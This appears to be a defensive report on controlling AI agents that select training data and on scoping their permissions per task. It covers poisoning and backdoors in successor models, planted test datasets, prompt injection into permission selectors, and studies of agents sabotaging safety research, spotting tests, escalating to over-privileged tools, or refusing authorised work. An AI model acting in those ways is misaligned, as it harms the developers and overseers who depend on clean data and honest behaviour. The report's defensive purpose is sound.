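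An agent could also inflate its successor's test scores by letting test questions into the training data. Mythos 5's review of the August report pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Nobody has suggested that a model caused this. But if exclusion can fail by accident, the agent that selects data shouldn't also control the exclusion list.

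The agent should therefore write only to a holding area, like the parser in the six-program example, and should not be able to change the filter job, the mixing proportions or the evaluation sets. Each document should also carry a permanent record of which model wrote, edited or selected it. If staff later distrust that model, they can remove its documents and train small models with and without them. Comparing these models might reveal a general bias but probably not a backdoor.

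Human review works far better before documents join the full corpus than afterward. Suppose an agent submits 10,000 documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough to backdoor a model in the experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues. A person who reads 120 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. Once the batch has joined the Olmo PDFs, that person would have to read 1.3 million documents for the same chance. An agent that spread the 250 over a hundred batches would be much harder to catch.

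Some agents can add to a successor model's training data without access to the data stores. If a developer trains on its own code or on records of its agents' work, every coding agent contributes to the next model. The reach graph should therefore include an edge from each of those agents to the training mix, and the developer should vet this material as carefully as an outside dataset.

### How far the handover has gone

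At Anthropic, an internal agent wrote more than half of the code staff and agents submitted for review in July 2026, according to Clinton. By the August report, Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged into its production systems. Clinton says this is safe mainly because the agents work in temporary virtual machines, away from production keys, and a person reviews the code before it takes effect.

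According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two companies' figures measure different things, but both are consistent with agents writing most of the code while people make many of the decisions.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's separate estimate that AI speeds up this work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At that pace, the pressure to remove human approvals is likely to grow, because each approval will delay more work.

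### Handing over the task in stages

A developer can hand over dataset admission in three stages and require evidence before each move. Clinton says Anthropic usually does something similar, enabling an agent for a small group, watching what it does, and then widening access.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Propose only | Read requests and samples, and write recommendations | A register entry, a named owner and a reach test of its account |
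| Act with approval | Prepare a dataset, which a separate program admits after a person approves | 300 past or live cases with no harmful recommendation, and 60 planted bad datasets with none accepted |
| Act within limits | Admit listed kinds of dataset, up to a daily limit | Months of approvals with few corrections, approvers who catch planted errors, and a successful revocation drill |

At the proposal stage, the engineer should decide each case before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence the decision. If the agent makes no harmful recommendations in n independent cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful recommendations is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 cases. A team that admits ten datasets a week would need 30 weeks to reach 300 cases, so it should also replay old requests, showing the agent only what the engineer knew at the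 time.

Agreement with the engineer isn't enough to show that the agent can refuse bad requests, because most requests are harmless. If the engineer approves 97% of them, an agent that approves everything will agree 97% of the time. The planted datasets test this ability to refuse, so they should include false licences, hidden instructions, test questions and text that nearly duplicates a private source. If the agent accepts none of 60 planted datasets, the developer can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than about 5% of similar ones.

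The planted datasets should arrive through the normal queue, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) developed a more demanding test for the UK AI Security Institute. They placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. A developer should want similar results for any model that will handle training data, since a few hundred routine cases may never give the model a reason to misbehave.

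When the agent begins to act with approval, the approver becomes part of the system being tested. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare request to allow an action is not a real safeguard. The approver should see the exact operation, the data it affects and the sources that influenced the agent, and should be able to approve once, narrow the request, edit it or refuse. Approvers who receive too many requests start to approve them mechanically. At five minutes each, 100 requests would take more than eight hours, so an approver who clears 100 a day can't be reading them properly. Supervisors can plant errors here as well to test the approver. If the approver misses 4 out of 20, the agent isn't ready to move on, even if its record looks good, because that record is based on the approver's corrections and the approver may have missed other errors.

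The approval should apply to one fingerprint of the dataset, so that the agent can't change the files after approval. The approver should also log in directly rather than reply through a message that the agent relays.

In the last stage, the agent admits some datasets without human approval. It is better to restrict these by source than by size, because a few hundred poisoned documents would easily fit under a size limit. For example, the agent could admit new snapshots from suppliers that a person has already vetted, as long as neither sensitivity label changes. People should continue to decide on user conversations, preference labels and anything from a new supplier. The survey likewise reserves human approval for high-risk actions such as deletions, permission changes and deployments. Clinton would remove deletion from the agent's tools altogether.

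The developer also has to check that the controls are still running. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. As a simple safeguard, the developer can test the filter every day with a harmless dataset that it must reject, and stop all admissions if the dataset gets through.

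After any change to its model, prompt or tools, the agent should return to acting with approval until it passes the planted cases again. The incident-response agent gained a new behaviour from a model upgrade alone, and Clinton advises security teams to plan for what models will be able to do in six months. The agent should be suspended immediately if it makes an unexplained admission or tries to use a credential that nobody gave it. Staff will then have to admit datasets by hand, so the engineers should keep admitting a few that way each month even when the agent is working well.

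## Granting an agent permissions for one task at a time

An agent with its own account and a named owner can still have far more access than it needs at a given moment. Suppose an agent removes near-copies from web text on Monday and checks a licensed archive for test questions on Tuesday. If its account covers both jobs, text that misleads it on Monday can also lead it to misuse the archive. With task-scoped permissions, the agent would have access to only the web text on Monday and only the archive on Tuesday.

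### Why companies settled for roles

Least privilege, read strictly, has always required permissions that match the task. Companies grant them by role because otherwise somebody would have to change an employee's access several times a day while the employee waited. As a result, much of that access goes unused. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

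An agent's task usually arrives as text that a program can read, whereas an employee's task may exist only in a conversation. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that having the task as text removes the old obstacle to per-task permissions, because a small model can read the task and choose the permissions in a fraction of a second. Some companies already grant staff temporary access on request, but they base the permissions on what the person asks for rather than on the task itself.

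International guidance also favours granting permissions per task. A meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus on AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The consensus's companion report on agents recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity, and adjust them as the task changes. It also recommends that agents get explicit authorisation for any further permissions, that the companies deploying agents decide which actions require authorisation, and that cloud providers supply isolated environments for agents to run in. These are principles, so developers still need a way to work out what a given task requires.

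### From a written task to an expired token

Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), describes a design in which the agent has no say in its own permissions. With the token's creation and expiry included, it works roughly like this:

1. A person or program submits a task, such as "summarise this page of the company wiki".
2. A selector outside the agent reads the task. It starts from the most that the agent's role allows, keeps only what a classifier thinks the task needs, and removes dangerous combinations.
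3. An issuer creates a short-lived token with the remaining permissions.
4. The agent works, and each service checks its requests against the token.
5. The token stops working when the task ends or its time runs out, whichever comes first.

For the wiki task, an engineering agent would get permission to read the wiki but not to use the twelve other tools its role allows. The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and riskier permissions need a higher score.

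The rules on combinations cover permissions that are safe separately but dangerous together. In one of Noyan's examples, someone asks an agent to look up a newly discovered software flaw online and check whether the training pipeline uses the affected library. The agent might legitimately have access to both model weights and the internet, which means it could send the weights out. A fixed rule can deny internet access to any agent that accesses weights, whatever its task.

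The selector has to be separate from the agent because a misled agent could invent reasons for needing more permissions. Even honest agents judge authorisation poorly. *SudoBench* (2026) gives models pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Without information about who had authorised what, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%, and got only 5.8% of pairs right. When they could see where instructions came from and which permissions applied, they refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but still carried out only about 62% of authorised ones. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) reports a similar split in office work, where some agents explored too widely and others abandoned legitimate tasks.

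A permission can also outlast its purpose within a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must carry a change from one file into another. The agent needs the second file for only part of the job, so PORTICO, the paper's access monitor, grants access to that file when the agent reaches it and withdraws access afterwards. The agent can ask for files that the task's rules already mention, but asking can't create a new permission.

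Choosing the right tool may not be enough either, because the agent can still use it on the wrong thing. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which derives the permitted operations from the written task. If the task is to pay a particular bill, PAuth should refuse a payment with a different amount or recipient.

### Noyan's test on 100 office tasks

To test the design, Noyan used a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote 600 requests that the company's staff might make. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the permissions it needed, chosen from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. One human reviewer relabelled 60 of the requests and disagreed with the model on 20. On a second look, the reviewer judged the human label wrong in ten cases and the model's label wrong in eight, and couldn't decide the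 other two.

Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The 15 permissions fall into three risk tiers. The riskiest tier has four permissions with a weight of 3 each, the middle tier has eight with a weight of 2, and the lowest has three with a weight of 1. An agent that holds all 15 therefore has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The main measure is how much of that exposure a system removes.

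| Permissions granted | Average exposure left | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Role limits alone | 22.4 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 4.9 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |

Granting permissions per task clearly left much less exposed than granting them per role. But the measure counts every permission the system removes, including ones the task needed, so a selector that granted nothing would score 100%. The role limits raised the classifier's score by 0.2 points only because they removed a needed permission from each of two tasks.

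The results also imply that even a perfect selector would have scored no more than about 85%. Of the 4.89 points of exposure that the classifier left, only 0.53 were unnecessary, so the tasks needed the other 4.36, plus at least 0.21 that the classifier wrongly withheld. The classifier's score of 84.4% is therefore close to the maximum, but it does not show how much access the classifier granted unnecessarily or wrongly withheld.

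Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and at least 90% of grants should be correct, averaged across permissions. No setting of the classifier met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the true share of tasks in which the classifier withholds a needed permission could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, but it is very unlikely to be below 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model given six examples, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23% for the classifier.

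Permission to read databases accounted for about a third of the risk-weighted unnecessary exposure, because one permission covered both harmless and private records. A better classifier may not fix this. Noyan suggests splitting the permission by sensitivity, which would need reliable labels. In the earlier paper, the reviewer and the model agreed on a task's sensitivity only 60% of the time, which is a good reason to have data owners set the labels. Noyan also tried replacing the classifier's decision about outside email with a fixed list. The share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%, and wrong grants also fell.

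The rules forbidding certain combinations of permissions made no difference while the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, they reduced three departments' exposure by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden pair. Noyan therefore recommends applying the rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, though the experiment didn't test this.

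The labels are based on the assumption that each task has only one smallest set of permissions, which isn't always true. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found several smallest sets, each allowing different operations, for about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface that gives programs access to Microsoft's office services. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

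### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Surplus permissions would matter less if an agent reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or skip its checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error.

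Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. All eleven are older than the leading models of late 2026.

Temporary failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool too early in 53 scenarios. It did so immediately in only five of them, and after two ordinary tools had failed in 35. Storage errors are routine in a training pipeline, so an agent would often be in situations where it is more likely to use surplus permissions.

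Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. For one small Qwen model, such training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged use to 27%. That rate is still too high to rely on such training to protect a database. If an agent's token doesn't cover the database, the agent can't write to it, however many errors it meets.

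### Elastic least privilege

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent often receives its permissions before its plan is complete. A selector that reads only the opening request therefore can't predict everything an open-ended task will need.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege for such tasks. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each loan expires automatically, and while it lasts the agent pays for it from a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

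s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The power w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to holding a forbidden combination of permissions. The main forbidden combination is access to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send or change something outside the system. s is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The issuer always refuses the third. Returning a permission doesn't lower s during the same session, because the agent may retain what it read.

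In the paper's example, an agent has to repair a failing build in a public code repository. It borrows read access at 1.5 units a minute while it looks for the fault. Six minutes later it adds write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and it returns both permissions after another six minutes. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have brought the total to 240 units.

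The budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold over time, even if an attacker controls it. An agent that starts with 600 units and gains 5 a minute can spend at most 900 in an hour, enough to hold 15 borrowed read permissions for the whole hour. But a thief can copy a model in under a minute, so Parkinson and colleagues say that any access whose misuse can't be undone should be forbidden or need approval at each use.

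The proposal comes with a simulated example but no experiment. In a separate study, the same three researchers and a colleague tested one part of it, showing the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on Yang's 544 scenarios. With labels, the large model Qwen3.5-397B chose a stronger tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios instead of 38.4%. Mostly it waited longer, since the share of scenarios in which it ever used a stronger tool fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Labels combined with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool reduced that share to 39.3%. Labels are easy to add, but the issuer still has to enforce the limits.

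### Poisoned tasks, refused tasks and new targets

An attacker who can write part of the task description can influence the selector. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a forum post, from direct injection, where the attacker controls part of the user's input. A selector that finishes before the agent opens any data avoids indirect injection. But if an engineer pastes a stranger's email into the task description, the selector also reads any instructions it contains.

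Noyan accepts that the classifier will grant too much in such cases, and relies on the role limits and forbidden combinations to contain the damage. That is a reasonable defence if the role is narrow. All 600 requests in the experiment were honest, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. A form with fixed fields, like the one for admitting datasets, would make an attack harder.

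Refusals create a different risk, because staff whose tasks keep failing will ask for broad access. If they responded to each of the 23% of tasks that lacked a permission by granting everything the role allowed, average exposure would rise from 4.9 to about 8.9. That is still far below the 22.4 they would reach by switching the selector off and relying on role limits alone. A developer should therefore treat wrongful refusals as a security problem as well as a nuisance.

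Asking a person to approve every missing permission isn't a complete solution. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. They suggest combining requests into one decision and reviewing the baseline when the same request recurs. A developer can also run the selector in observe-only mode at first, which records what it would have refused without blocking anything.

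Adding a selector gives attackers another attractive target besides the issuer. The selector doesn't need to open any data or hold a signing key, and if the issuer enforces the role limits itself, an attacker who takes over the selector can get only what each role allows. The selector's code, model and training examples all need the strictest alteration label, because anyone who poisons the examples can train the selector to grant too much access.

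### Permissions for a data-cleaning agent

Suppose an agent cleans web text and licensed text for training. Its permissions divide into three groups.

| When the agent gets it | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Read the cleaning rules, run approved tools without internet access, add entries to its own log |
| Selected for each task | Read the named dataset, write to a holding area for that task, compare text with fingerprints of test questions |
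| Only after a person approves | Read user conversations, change a filter rule, send data to a new outside address |

The fixed permissions are the same for every task and could do little harm. The selected permissions depend on the dataset. The agent should never be able to open model weights, create accounts or grant permissions, so these actions belong on the forbidden list. A person should decide whether to grant any other permission, because a mistake could expose private data or affect every later dataset.

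Most cleaning requests are more uniform than office requests. If an engineer selects the March forum crawl and "remove near-copies" on a form, a lookup table can select the permissions without a classifier. A classifier is useful for free-text requests, and an agent investigating unexplained faults could get temporary permissions as it needs them.

In the invented example of the dataset-admission agent, the narrow account reached web and licensed text worth 4 and had a 6% yearly chance of theft or misuse, for an expected loss of 0.24. With per-task permissions, if three-quarters of the agent's tasks need only the web text, worth 1, and the rest need only the licensed text, worth 3, the average reach falls to 1.5 and the expected loss to 0.09. A selector with a 1% chance of compromise could expose all 4, which adds 0.04 and brings the total to 0.13, a little over half the original. This assumes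 that each task starts in a fresh environment, because an intruder who stayed from one task to the next would collect every token.

None of these experiments used a training pipeline. Noyan's requests were for office work such as querying customer records or writing to auditors, and Yang's scenarios were simulations. A developer should therefore measure the failure rate on its own tasks. One engineer can write realistic requests without seeing the list of permissions, and another can label which permissions each request needs. In Noyan's earlier work, comparing requests with role limits in this way exposed 46 cases where a plausible task needed something its role didn't allow, and revising the limits and the company policy reduced the number to three.

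The developer can then run the selector in observe-only mode on 300 new tasks. If 20 or fewer tasks lack a permission they need, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of such tasks is below Noyan's 10% limit. The developer should count unnecessary grants separately, weighting them by the sensitivity labels of the data they would have made accessible.
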